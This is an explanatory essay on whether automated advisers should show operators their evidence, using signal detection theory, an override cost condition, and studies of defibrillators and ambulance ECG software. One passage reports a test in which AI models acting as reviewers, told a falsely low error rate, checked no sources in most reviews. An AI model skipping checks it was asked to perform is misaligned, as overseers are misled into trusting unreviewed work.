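# When an AI should withhold or show its evidence to a human operator

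## What a machine can show its operator, and when showing more helps

Many machines analyse instrument readings, images or documents and advise a person who then has to act. Designers differ over how much to show that person. An automated defibrillator in a railway station may announce that a shock is advised without showing the heart trace, whereas a control-room panel may show every reading and leave the conclusion to the engineer. Operators act faster and more uniformly when the evidence is hidden, but they lose the means of noticing that the machine is wrong. Showing the evidence lets them check the advice, though it also gives them grounds, sometimes bad ones, for rejecting good advice. Whether showing it helps depends on how often the machine errs, how well the operator can recognise its errors, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

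Suppose sensors on a waterworks pump record its vibration and the temperature of its bearings, and a technician has to decide whether to stop it. The screen could show only the vibration curve and the temperature. It could also show those readings with either the words "bearing failing" or the words "stop the pump" beside them. Or it could show only the words "stop the pump".

The curve and the temperature are *evidence*, the measurements, images, documents or records on which a machine bases its conclusion. "Bearing failing" is a *verdict*, a statement about what is the case. "Stop the pump" is a *directive*, an instruction or recommendation about what to do. The step from verdict to directive is easy to overlook. A technician who reads that a bearing is failing may still run the pump until morning because the town needs the water. If the message is "stop the pump", an engineer who never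 saw this waterworks has already settled that trade-off.

The empty screen is a *directive-only design*. *Interface opacity* is the broader term for how much of the evidence and reasoning an interface hides from its operator. It is a matter of degree, since a screen might show the temperature but not the vibration. An *override* is an operator's decision to act against the machine's output, rightly or wrongly.

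An *explanation* is the machine's account of why it reached its output, such as a statement that high-frequency vibration counted most. It is not evidence, and it may be inaccurate. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) criticizes software that recommends an answer and then justifies it. It cites research in which people became over-confident even when the explanations contained no useful information. A technician needs the curve as well as the explanation to check a claim about vibration.

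### The stages of automation

The usual framework for this subject comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a lower or higher degree. In all four designs, the pump's sensors automate the first stage. Giving a verdict automates the second and giving a directive automates the third, but the technician still carries out the action by hand. A pump that shut itself down would automate all four stages.

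A machine that shows its readings with "stop the pump" is as automated as one that shows only "stop the pump", because both do the same work. They differ only in whether the technician sees what the machine observed and how it interpreted it. How much to show is therefore a separate choice from how much to automate, and a designer can automate a decision heavily while still showing everything behind it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes an operator who joins only at the point of decision, after the machine has observed and interpreted the situation, and who has to work backwards from the suggestion to check it.

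The stages are more useful for classifying designs than for predicting what operators will do. Replying to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to real operating environments. The same caution applies to any calculation about operators.

### Detecting the machine's errors

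An operator who can see the evidence has to detect which of the machine's directives are wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this task as the core of oversight and analyses it with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. Rejecting a wrong directive is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a right directive is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection, because the operator has rightly rejected the suspicion of an error.

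*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag. Both terms apply to the machine as a detector of failing bearings and to the technician as a detector of the machine's mistakes.

A worn bearing and a healthy one under heavy load can produce similar curves, so the technician must decide how odd a curve has to look before overruling the machine. This is a *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence a person requires before answering yes to a question, here whether the machine is wrong. With a lower threshold, the technician catches more of the machine's errors (hits) but also overrules it more often when it is right (false alarms).

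Signal detection theory measures an operator's skill at telling wrong directives from right ones separately from their readiness to object. This skill, called discriminability, is the difference between how suspicious wrong and right directives look on average, in standard deviations. An operator who catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of right directives has a discriminability of about two, and so does one who catches 98% and rejects 50%. The second operator catches more errors only because they object more readily.

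Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* derives the best decision threshold. Applied to an overseer, the rule uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the machine is wrong divided by its probability if the machine is right. The operator should overrule the machine when this ratio exceeds the prior odds that the machine is right, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm (overruling a correct machine) relative to the harm of a miss (accepting a wrong one). The threshold should therefore be higher when errors are rare and lower when misses are more harmful. Airport baggage screeners face both conditions, and Landy cites evidence that people choose thresholds poorly when the probability of a target is far from 50%.

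A display can change how much evidence people require before saying yes. In Benk and Miller's experiment (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026), recommendations lowered that threshold, though accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Automation bias, deskilling and meaningful oversight

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking other information. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes it among people who read mammograms with detection software, whose misses and false alarms both increase when the software fails. A glance at the evidence may be an adequate check, and a good use of the operator's time, when the machine is almost never wrong.

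*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. Failure to acquire a skill is harder to notice than its loss. A test could show that a veteran technician who no longer reads curves has lost the skill, but a newcomer who never learned to read them shows no decline.

Oversight is *meaningful* when the overseer has the information, skill, time and authority to detect and correct the machine's errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list five preconditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them, interpret them correctly, be able to act, and have an intervention that is feasible at the time. Showing the evidence secures only the first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses a shorter list from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access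 (knowing what one needs to know), self-control and fitting intentions. A technician who understands the evidence but may not restart the pump without a manager's signature has epistemic access but lacks causal power. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people carry responsibility for harm they cannot prevent.

### The override condition

An expected-value calculation combines these factors. Let *q* be the chance that the directive is right. Let *c* be the chance that an operator who sees the evidence catches a wrong directive, and *f* the chance that they overturn a right one. In signal detection terms, *c* is the operator's sensitivity and *f* is one minus their specificity. Let L₁ be the loss from following a wrong directive, L₂ the loss from overriding a right one, and *d* the loss from the delay while the operator looks.

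The comparison is with an operator who always obeys. That operator suffers L₁ whenever the machine is wrong, and nothing otherwise. Showing the evidence changes this in three ways. With probability (1 − q)c the machine is wrong and the operator catches it, which saves L₁. With probability qf the machine is right and the operator overturns it, which costs L₂. And every case costs *d*. Showing the evidence therefore pays when

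(1 − q)cL₁ > qfL₂ + d

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed an early test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test uses each one's probabilities of misses and false alarms, how good or bad each outcome would be, and the prior probability of a failure.

If delay costs nothing, the condition rearranges to

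c/f > [q/(1 − q)] × (L₂/L₁)

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the operator is to reject a wrong directive than a right one, and the right-hand side is Landy's best threshold. The threshold rises quickly as the machine improves. With equal losses, the ratio must exceed 19 at q = 0.95 and 99 at q = 0.99.

Take an invented example with equal losses and no delay. The expert catches 60% of wrong directives and overturns 2% of right ones (c = 0.6, f = 0.02). The novice catches 30% and overturns 10% (c = 0.3, f = 0.10). Over 1,000 cases, counting in units of one loss:

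| Operator | q | Wrong directives | Errors caught | Right directives overturned | Net effect of showing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.95 | 50 | 30 | 19 | +11 |
| Novice | 0.95 | 50 | 15 | 95 | −80 |
| Expert | 0.99 | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about −14 |
| Novice | 0.99 | 10 | 3 | 99 | −96 |

The novice does badly because the 10% false-alarm rate applies to 950 right directives, while the catch rate applies to only 50 wrong ones. As the machine improves, the same imbalance affects the expert. Showing evidence stops helping this expert when the machine is right more than about 96.8% of the time, and stops helping this novice above 75%.

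Those figures change a lot when one mistake is worse than the other. At q = 0.99, the expert breaks even if following a wrong directive is 3.3 times as bad as overriding a correct one. That ratio is plausible if the first mistake destroys a pump and the second wastes an hour. At q = 0.95, the novice breaks even at a ratio of about 6.3.

The delay from examining evidence is a reason to show less. The expert's net gain of 11 per 1,000 cases disappears if the delay from each look at the curve adds more than 1.1% of a loss. Even a flawless checker (c = 1, f = 0) is worth having only while the machine's error rate exceeds d/L₁. Miller favours tools that offer evidence for and against the operator's own ideas and need not recommend anything, but proposes them for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions where the operator has time to explore.

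Information can make a skilled operator worse if the operator sets the wrong threshold for overturning a directive. An operator with the best threshold would ignore weak evidence and obey, so evidence that took no effort to examine would never do harm. The expert's figures imply a discriminability of about 2.3 under the standard model, in which suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for right and wrong directives. With that discriminability and the best threshold for q = 0.99, the expert would catch only 2 of the 10 errors and overturn about 1 right directive, for a net gain of about 1 correct decision instead of a net loss of 14. The novice's discriminability is about 0.76, so even at q = 0.95 the best threshold is high enough that the novice would almost always obey.

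People do adjust, at least in the right direction. In the labelling experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as the targets became rarer. If overseers behave like annotators, *c* and *f* both fall as the machine improves, and the table, which holds them fixed between q = 0.95 and q = 0.99, probably overstates both the damage from wrongful overrides and the number of errors people will catch.

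To use the condition, an organisation must measure its terms. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build, defend and test, suggests estimating *c* by planting faults and recording how many the reviewer finds. It also recommends comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because a person who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs is not reviewing. For *q*, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of clean audits needed to justify skipping review below some error rate is roughly three divided by that rate. A break-even rate of 4.5% requires about 67 clean audits, and a rate of 1% requires about 300.

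### What the condition leaves out

The always-obedient operator is a convenient fiction. Miller notes that people often ignore recommendations because they do not trust them, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that distrust, or too much confidence in one's own ability, leads people to override outputs that were accurate. Some will do this with a bare directive too. Write c₀ and f₀ for the rates at which an operator with no evidence rejects wrong and right directives. The condition becomes

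(1 − q)(c − c₀)L₁ > q(f − f₀)L₂ + d

The correction can reverse the result. Suppose the expert, given only "stop the pump", would disobey 5% of the time whether or not the machine was right. At q = 0.99, showing the evidence then stops the expert from following 5 or 6 wrong instructions per 1,000 cases. It also prevents about 30 overrides of correct instructions, because evidence can persuade a doubtful expert to comply. The total gain is about 35 per 1,000 cases, where the original comparison gave a loss of 14.

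Srivastava and colleagues asked volunteers recruited online to play a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a simulated AI. In the second of two studies, with 90 participants, the AI was right in 60% of scenarios and failed under particular weather conditions. All participants saw charts of the proposed trajectory, and some groups also saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle. The extra information reduced final agreement with wrong advice towards 40% and raised agreement with right advice towards 100%, but only the reduction was statistically significant. Participants who saw the extra information also reported more effort.

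The participants were not experts, so the result is some evidence that novices can benefit from extra information. But they had six practice rounds and no time limit, and the groups with extra information also received the adviser's judgement of whether conditions were risky, which was always correct. Part of the benefit may have come from that judgement rather than from the evidence.

A second simplification is to assume that an expert who catches an error also corrects it. This holds for the pump, where rejecting the wrong option leaves only the right one, but many decisions have more than two options. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, showing them the model's two leading answers. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.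 Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. Participants saw candidate answers rather than evidence, so these figures are only a rough guide to *c* and *f*. But if the expert corrected only 28.9% of the errors caught, the 30 caught at q = 0.95 would yield about 9 good outcomes, against 19 wrongful overrides.

The catch rate also depends on what the operator believes about the machine. *Counting the Bandages* reports a test in which the reviewers were apparently AI models, not people. When their instructions gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, they checked no sources in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they checked at least some sources in every review. A reassuring label on the pump's screen might similarly lead a technician to ignore the curve displayed there.

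Finally, *c* and *f* describe an operator at one moment, and the display changes them over time. A novice who sees curves every day, and learns how each case turned out, may become an expert. On the invented figures, showing curves to a novice produces a net loss of 80 over the first 1,000 cases. An expert gains 11 per 1,000, so it takes more than 7,000 further cases to make up the loss. Hiding the curves avoids that loss but leaves the waterworks with nobody who can read one when the sensor software fails, which the condition doesn't take into account. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine to keep reviewers competent. Technicians could do some of it on recordings of past failures, where a wrongful override does no harm.

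## Defibrillators that hide the heart trace and defibrillators that show it

A defibrillator sends a strong electric current through the chest to stop a disordered heart rhythm so that the heart's own pacemaker can resume control. It can help with only two of the four rhythms that rescuers find in cardiac arrest, when the heart has stopped pumping blood. The two *shockable* rhythms are ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle of the heart's lower chambers quivers without a coordinated beat, and pulseless ventricular tachycardia, in which those chambers contract regularly but so fast that they pump little or no blood. A shock does not help in asystole, where the heart's electrical activity has almost ceased, or in pulseless electrical activity, where the signals look organised but produce no pulse. Patients with these non-shockable rhythms depend on chest compressions and drugs, and pausing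 compressions to deliver a useless shock harms them.

In manual mode, a defibrillator displays the heart trace (the electrocardiogram, or ECG) without classifying it or giving advice, and the operator decides whether to shock and at what energy. An automated external defibrillator (AED) classifies the trace itself and announces whether it advises a shock. Most AEDs are semi-automatic, so the operator still presses the button. Public models usually hide the trace, but some AEDs, mostly those for trained responders, display it. Many hospital and ambulance defibrillators can work in either manual or AED mode.

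### What a bystander could do with a trace

A person who has never learned to read a heart trace gains little from seeing one. Even students on health courses are unsure which rhythms are shockable. In the survey *Knowledge, Attitudes and Perceived Preparedness Regarding Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Automated External Defibrillator*, 62.3% of students answered correctly for ventricular fibrillation and 48.2% for pulseless ventricular tachycardia, but only about a quarter did for asystole or for pulseless electrical activity. All the sixth-year students were right about fibrillation, but only 37.5% were right about asystole. Many students chose "I don't know", which would probably cause delay at a real arrest.

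According to *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, survival from witnessed fibrillation falls by 10–12% for every minute without a shock, or by 3–4% if somebody is giving chest compressions and rescue breaths (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR). When a lone bystander stops compressions to puzzle over a trace, the patient's chance of survival falls at the faster rate.

The design of an AED also limits what a bystander could do with the trace. The device charges only if its own analysis calls for a shock, so a bystander who spots fibrillation that it has missed cannot make it give a shock. The bystander can override the AED only by not pressing the button when it advises a shock.

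Bystanders do well without seeing the heart trace. Ambulance Victoria's *VACAR Annual Report 2016 2017* (2024) reports that among cardiac arrest patients with a shockable rhythm in the Australian state of Victoria, 45% of those first shocked with a public AED left hospital alive, compared with 32% of those first shocked by paramedics. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the two groups, and people who collapse near a public AED are often seen collapsing. But much of the difference probably comes from speed, since the ambulance service took a median of 9.2 minutes from the emergency call to deliver a first shock.

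### How an AED classifies a rhythm

The pads that deliver the shock also pick up the heart's electrical signal. Chest compressions distort this signal, so a conventional AED asks everyone to stop touching the patient while it records a few seconds of undisturbed trace. Its software then measures features of the recording. *Pulseless ventricular tachycardia*, a teaching article for emergency doctors on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, explains that an AED may run up to 18 algorithms. The most important ones measure the heart rate and the width and height of the QRS complex, the spike that each beat of the lower chambers makes on the trace.

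The American Heart Association's scheme for testing AEDs sets numerical boundaries between its rhythm categories. Fibrillation has an amplitude above 200 microvolts, which is two small squares on standard ECG paper. Asystole stays below 100 microvolts for more than four seconds. Fine fibrillation lies between those limits and can look nearly flat. Ventricular tachycardia counts as rapid at 150 beats a minute or more, and an AED should then shock it.

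Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, tested a more elaborate version on 285 patients of the Paris Fire Brigade. One minute into each two-minute round of CPR, the AED analyses 16 seconds of trace while compressions continue. If the rhythm looks shockable, it prompts the rescuers to stop and checks five more seconds of trace without compressions. Otherwise, compressions continue to the end of the round, and a standard five-second analysis follows. This is meant to catch fibrillation that returns soon after a shock, as it very often does.

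Three emergency physicians classified the recorded rhythms, and the researchers compared these labels with 3,144 AED decisions. When they counted each two-stage check as one decision, the AED detected 657 of 692 episodes of fibrillation, a sensitivity of 94.9%. It wrongly advised a shock for 10 of 1,720 non-shockable rhythms. All 35 misses came from checks that began during compressions, and in 29 of them the AED never prompted a pause, which would have given it a clean trace.

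The standard analyses, which used undisturbed traces, detected all 283 episodes of fibrillation, but the selection of patients almost guaranteed this. The study included only people for whom the AED's first analysis had advised a shock, so it left out anyone whose fibrillation that analysis had missed.

Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, avoided that problem by examining children's cardiac arrests regardless of what the AED had advised. They used 1,600 segments of heart trace from 328 patients whom the same fire brigade had treated between 2010 and 2018. The AEDs missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms, a sensitivity of 89.4%, and wrongly classified 3 of 1,515 non-shockable rhythms as shockable.

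| Rhythm | Correct decisions, Didon and colleagues | Correct decisions, Menant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 657 of 692 | 71 of 73 |
| Fine ventricular fibrillation | not in the main results | 3 of 6 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | not in the main results | 2 of 6 |
| Asystole | 617 of 619 | 985 of 985 |
| Normal rhythm | 16 of 16 | 114 of 114 |
| Other organised rhythms | 1,077 of 1,085 | 413 of 416 |

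Both sets of results probably make the AEDs look somewhat better than they are. Menant and colleagues excluded traces with interference or a pacemaker from this test, and both studies dropped rhythms that the physicians could not agree on. The manufacturer, Schiller Médical, also employs some of the researchers on each study.

Even so, the children's results strongly support hiding the trace from bystanders. The AEDs advised 79 shocks, 3 of them wrongly. An untrained person with a screen could have prevented at most those 3 and might have refused some of the 76 correct ones. Under the override condition from the previous section, a novice would need to be extremely good at telling needless shocks from correct ones.

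### Why AEDs miss ventricular tachycardia

Seven of the nine rhythms that the AEDs missed in children were among the twelve cases of fine fibrillation and rapid tachycardia. Ordinary fibrillation is easy to recognise because it is chaotic and few other rhythms resemble it. Ventricular tachycardia is regular, and it can look like a fast rhythm that starts in the upper chambers and needs no shock in an arrest protocol. Unlike people in fibrillation, some people with ventricular tachycardia still have a pulse. An AED cannot check for a pulse, so it has to estimate from the trace whether the patient is likely to have one.

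Most AEDs treat ventricular tachycardia as shockable only above about 150 beats a minute, because faster rates are more likely to cause an arrest and because a bystander might otherwise shock someone whose heart is still pumping. Some of the misses therefore result from a threshold the designers chose. These misses affect patients with weak hearts, who may arrest at 130 to 150 beats a minute. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog cites tests in which certain AEDs advised a shock only above 180 beats a minute and others only above 250. It also reports that sensitivity to ventricular tachycardia ranged from 63% to 83% in several studies.

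The American Heart Association's goals allow for this weakness. *Rhythm Analysis during Compressions*, by Lukas, Bray and colleagues, lists them as more than 90% sensitivity for fibrillation but only more than 75% for ventricular tachycardia. The review, a draft for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (which assesses the evidence behind national guidelines), reports that the Paris AED with analysis during compressions had 71.4% sensitivity for tachycardia, just short of the goal.

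In some of the cases missed in Menant and colleagues' study, the heart rate was just under 150. In others, fibrillation was so rapid that it resembled electrical noise from muscle. The three false alarms came from traces with an unusually tall T wave, the bump that follows each QRS complex. The software counted both the QRS complex and the T wave as beats, which doubled the measured heart rate. A trained reader would probably recognise this double counting at a glance, so these errors are good candidates for human correction.

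### The team that saw the tachycardia and could not shock it

Dr. Smith's ECG Blog describes a case in which trained staff saw the heart trace and read it correctly. A 71-year-old man in intensive care with septic shock went into cardiac arrest. A nurse attached a defibrillator and put it in AED mode. A separate monitor showed the team a regular rhythm with very wide complexes at about 170 beats a minute. They recognised ventricular tachycardia and knew the man needed a shock at once.

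The team waited for the defibrillator to advise a shock, but it only kept repeating that it was analysing. The doctor could not remember how to use its manual mode, assumed that the defibrillator was faulty and sent for another. The team continued CPR and gave drugs. By the time the second defibrillator arrived, the man's circulation had returned, and his heart soon went back to a normal rhythm.

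Adding a screen to this defibrillator would have changed little, because the trace was already visible on the monitor. In terms of the preconditions for oversight that Gaube and colleagues list, the cue was available and the team noticed and correctly interpreted it, but they could not act on it. A labelled button for switching to manual mode, or regular practice in using it, would have helped more.

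The case cannot show how often this happens, and the patient recovered without the shock. It is also unclear why the defibrillator did not advise one. A rate of 170 is above the usual threshold but below the one that some models use, and movement or chest compressions can also disturb the analysis. The team's mistake about the fault is still informative, because a directive-only device that does not advise a shock looks the same to its operator whether it is broken, affected by interference or following its rate rule. A message such as "tachycardia below shock threshold" would have told a doctor when to take over.

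### Trained crews reading the trace themselves

In a Danish pilot study under easy conditions, 14 ambulance staff and an AED each classified the same 20 heart rhythms (Betzer and Lyngby, 2017, in *Meeting abstracts from the first European Emergency Medical Services congress (EMS2016)*). The staff were right 93% of the time and took an average of 6.4 seconds per rhythm, while the AED was right every time and took 6.7 seconds.

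The study is very small, since only 14 of the 39 invited staff chose to take part, and they answered an online questionnaire rather than treating patients. The test included only two examples of slow ventricular tachycardia and apparently no interference, so it contained few of the cases in which a person might outperform the machine. The abstract does not separate missed shocks from unnecessary ones. In practice, crews in manual mode tend to deliver shocks a few seconds sooner, but they also tend to give more shocks to patients whose rhythm does not call for one.

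If a person and an AED need about the same time to read a clean trace, any longer pause in AED mode must come from something else, such as voice prompts or charging.

### Victoria's switch from manual to semi-automatic mode

The largest comparison comes from Victoria, Australia, where paramedics had used manual defibrillation for years before adopting a protocol that used semi-automatic mode in October 2012. *Manual Versus Semiautomatic Rhythm Analysis and Defibrillation for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Nehme, Andrew and colleagues, 2017) covers 14,776 adults who had arrests of presumed cardiac cause between July 2005 and June 2015, 10,224 under the manual protocol and 4,552 under the semi-automatic one. The researchers expected the new protocol to bring faster shocks and better survival.

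Shocks did come faster. Among patients who started in a shockable rhythm, the share shocked within two minutes of the crew's arrival rose from 58.9% to 69.2%. But patients did worse, as the table shows. It gives odds ratios for the semi-automatic protocol relative to the manual one, adjusted for the characteristics of the arrest and for the trend over time. A ratio below 1 means the outcome became less likely.

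| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First shock within two minutes of arrival | 1.72 | 1.32–2.26 |
| First shock restored a normal rhythm | 0.73 | 0.51–1.06 |
| Circulation returned before hospital | 0.81 | 0.68–0.96 |
| Survived the event | 0.74 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 0.71 | 0.55–0.92 |

An odds ratio of 0.71 is a large effect. About 11% of treated adults in Victoria survived in 2016–17. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 0.71 would lower survival to about 8%, or three more deaths for every 100 patients. Nehme and colleagues concluded that advanced life support crews should train in manual defibrillation.

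The switch changed several things at once, so the study cannot establish whether hiding the trace from experts kills patients. In manual mode, the paramedic sees the trace, makes the decision and controls the timing, while in semi-automatic mode the machine does both of the latter, whether or not the trace stays on the screen.

### Could the hidden trace explain the result?

Hiding the trace could have caused deaths if the machine missed shockable rhythms that paramedics would have recognised. A rough calculation suggests this effect was small. In Victoria in 2016–17, 34% of adults with a shockable rhythm survived to leave hospital. Applying the odds ratio of 0.71 lowers that figure by 7 percentage points, to about 27%.

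If the defibrillators missed 5% of shockable rhythms, close to the rate in the Paris adults, and paramedics would have caught every one, the effect on overall survival would be small. A conventional AED analyzes the rhythm again after two minutes, and that delay, with CPR in progress, lowers survival by about 8 percentage points. Averaged over all patients with shockable rhythms, the loss is 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 points. Even a miss rate of 20% would reduce survival by only 1.6 points. A tachycardia that the machine missed repeatedly would do more harm, but it is much rarer than fibrillation.

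A visible trace might also let a crew notice fibrillation that returns between analyses. Didon and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of patients fibrillate again after a successful first shock, and that 82% of these relapses happen within a minute. A conventional AED doesn't analyse the rhythm again until two minutes have passed. But compressions obscure the trace for human readers too, so a crew would have to catch the relapse during a pause for breaths.

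A study of the Paris AED, which looks for relapses during compressions, partly tests how much earlier detection helps. Lukas and colleagues compared 285 patients treated with the Paris AED to 285 earlier patients treated with a conventional one. Survival to hospital discharge did not differ significantly (hazard ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.78–1.18), though it was better in a subgroup of arrests in public places that an AED reached quickly. The study used historical controls and was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it showed no sign of an effect as large as Victoria's.

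### Pauses in compressions and other changes

Pauses in chest compressions are a better candidate. Compressions keep some blood flowing to the heart and brain, and that flow drops as soon as they stop. The *Pre-Hospital Defibrillation Position Paper* from PHECC, Ireland's regulator of ambulance practitioners, warns that a defibrillator in AED mode can take up to 30 seconds to analyse and charge, typically with no CPR in the meantime. A manual rhythm check usually stops compressions for 8 or 9 seconds, whereas an AED analysis takes about 17.

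*Perishock pause* examined the association between such pauses and survival in 815 North American patients with shockable rhythms. When compressions stopped for 20 seconds or more before the shock, the odds of survival were about half those of patients with short pauses (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.27–0.82). Pauses with conventional AEDs can easily last that long. In a second comparison that Lukas and colleagues review, the median pause before a shock was 22 seconds with a conventional AED and 8 seconds with one that analysed the rhythm during compressions.

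These figures could account for Victoria's result. If survival is 34% with short pauses, an odds ratio of 0.47 puts it at about 19% with long ones. Moving half of the shockable patients from short pauses to long ones would then reduce average survival to about 27%, as an odds ratio of 0.71 would. This assumes that long pauses cause the lower survival, which an observational study cannot establish, since crews may pause longer with patients who are harder to treat.

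Pauses would also explain how survival could fall even though shocks came sooner. The two-minute target measures the time from the crew's arrival to the first shock. A crew can meet it by attaching the pads at once, but still has to stand back for 20 seconds while the machine analyses and charges. The crew then repeats that pause every two minutes, even for patients who never need a shock. Only 26% of the adults whom Victoria's ambulance service treated in 2016–17 had a shockable rhythm, so most patients were in this group.

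Part of the apparent harm may come from the statistical method. The researchers used an interrupted time series, in which they estimated the trend before the change and tested whether later results departed from it. Nehme, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests in Victoria, 2003–2022*, found that the odds of surviving a witnessed, shockable arrest rose steadily until 2009 and then levelled off until 2017. If the earlier model projected the rise beyond 2012, a plateau that began three years before the switch would look like harm from the switch. But bystanders were giving CPR more often in these years, which should have kept survival rising, and the later study did not adjust for that. The plateau may therefore conceal worse results from ambulance treatment.

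Survival eventually improved in 2018 and 2019, when Victoria introduced a smartphone app that sends volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests, a public register of AEDs, and CPR training for paramedics with feedback and debriefing. None of these depends on who reads the trace, and with so many influences it is difficult to attribute a rise or fall in the state's survival rate to a single change.

Semi-automatic mode probably harmed patients in Victoria, but there is little evidence that hiding the trace was the main cause. To test the display fairly, researchers could give two groups of paramedics the same semi-automatic defibrillator, with the same prompts and charging time, and cover the screen for one group.

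### Which mode guidelines give to whom

Under resuscitation guidelines, bystanders should switch on an AED and follow its prompts, and only trained professionals should use manual mode. In its position paper, PHECC says that advanced paramedics should use manual mode for patients of all ages, while ordinary paramedics may consider it. PHECC bases this policy on the long pause in AED mode, so the policy doesn't depend on experts reading traces more accurately than the machine.

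Hospitals are harder to classify, because their staff range from specialists who defibrillate every week to nurses who may do so once in several years. The case for AED mode is also weaker there. About 60% of arrests in public places are shockable, according to *Impact of Bystander Automated External Defibrillator Use on Survival and Functional Outcomes* (2018), but in hospital the figure is nearer 25%. Most pauses for analysis on a ward therefore interrupt compressions without leading to a shock. But a nurse who can start AED mode immediately may save minutes while a doctor is on the way. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog recommends that staff with a dual-mode defibrillator learn both to recognise ventricular tachycardia and to switch modes.

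Analyzing the rhythm during compressions might eventually remove much of the reason for preferring manual mode. Lukas and colleagues, who searched for studies up to March 2025, found that it shortened pauses in compressions and found no evidence of harm. They still judged the evidence too weak to support routine use, and suggested that ambulance services assess it in trials. If such trials succeed, the remaining argument for manual mode will be that a trained reader can catch the device's errors, chiefly missed tachycardias. An AED that displayed the trace and let a qualified operator overrule a "no shock" decision would keep that benefit without making the operator read every rhythm.

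## Ambulance ECGs that print both the trace and the machine's reading

When a patient has chest pain, an ambulance crew uses the defibrillator to record a 12-lead electrocardiogram. They attach ten electrodes to the chest, wrists and ankles, and the device turns the signals into 12 traces, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. Crews read the traces on paper because most screens are too small to show them accurately. On many devices, software also analyses the traces and prints its conclusion on the same paper. The trained crew then has both the evidence and a verdict, unlike a bystander using an AED, who gets a directive and usually can't see the evidence. If the traces and the software's conclusion seem to conflict, the crew must decide which to believe.

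The most urgent question is whether the patient is having an ST elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack in which a blockage completely closes one of the heart's arteries. The ST segment, the stretch of trace just after the QRS complex, normally runs nearly level with the baseline, but in a STEMI it rises in the leads that face the injured muscle. Doctors at a specialist centre can reopen the artery with a balloon and a wire mesh tube, and the heart loses muscle until they do. A crew that misses a STEMI may take the patient to the wrong hospital or leave them at home, while a false alarm calls out the specialist team unnecessarily.

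Reading the trace is difficult even for doctors. EMOttawa Blog's *Computer based ECG interpretation* (2021) summarizes a review of 78 studies, in which average accuracy on ECGs of all kinds was 42% for medical students, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology trainees.

### Three patients whose heart attacks the crews missed

Three deaths appear in HSSIB's *12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs) in ambulance services*, a 2025 report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body.

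The first patient was a 29-year-old woman who was vomiting and had chest and arm pain. The software marked her ECG as abnormal and indicated a likely anterior infarct, a heart attack affecting the front of the heart. Her age and healthy appearance reassured the paramedic and the emergency medical technician, who each had more than eight years' experience. They read the trace as normal and told her so, and she decided not to go to hospital. Later that day a second crew found her in cardiac arrest and could not save her.

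The second patient was an 85-year-old woman with nausea but no chest pain. The software again detected an abnormality. Her crew saw the finding but did not believe it, partly because patients' movements had produced inaccurate readings on earlier calls. They left her at home, and she died of a heart attack that afternoon.

In the third case, the interpretation software was not active. A newly qualified paramedic and a technician attended a 33-year-old man with chest pain, vomiting and a history of panic attacks. They read his ECG as a normal but fast rhythm and suspected anxiety. A hospital consultant later recognised a STEMI on the ECG, but the man died before he could reach a specialist centre. The ambulance trust then considered adding recognition software to its devices.

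Both women's crews had reasons to doubt the warnings, since heart attacks are rare at 29 and the software does make mistakes. But dismissing a correct warning is much worse than making an unnecessary trip to hospital. Suppose it is 50 times as bad, and that only one in ten such warnings is right. By the override condition, the crew should then dismiss the warning only if the trace and symptoms are at least 5.6 times as likely with a false warning as with a true one, and a healthy appearance is weak evidence by that standard.

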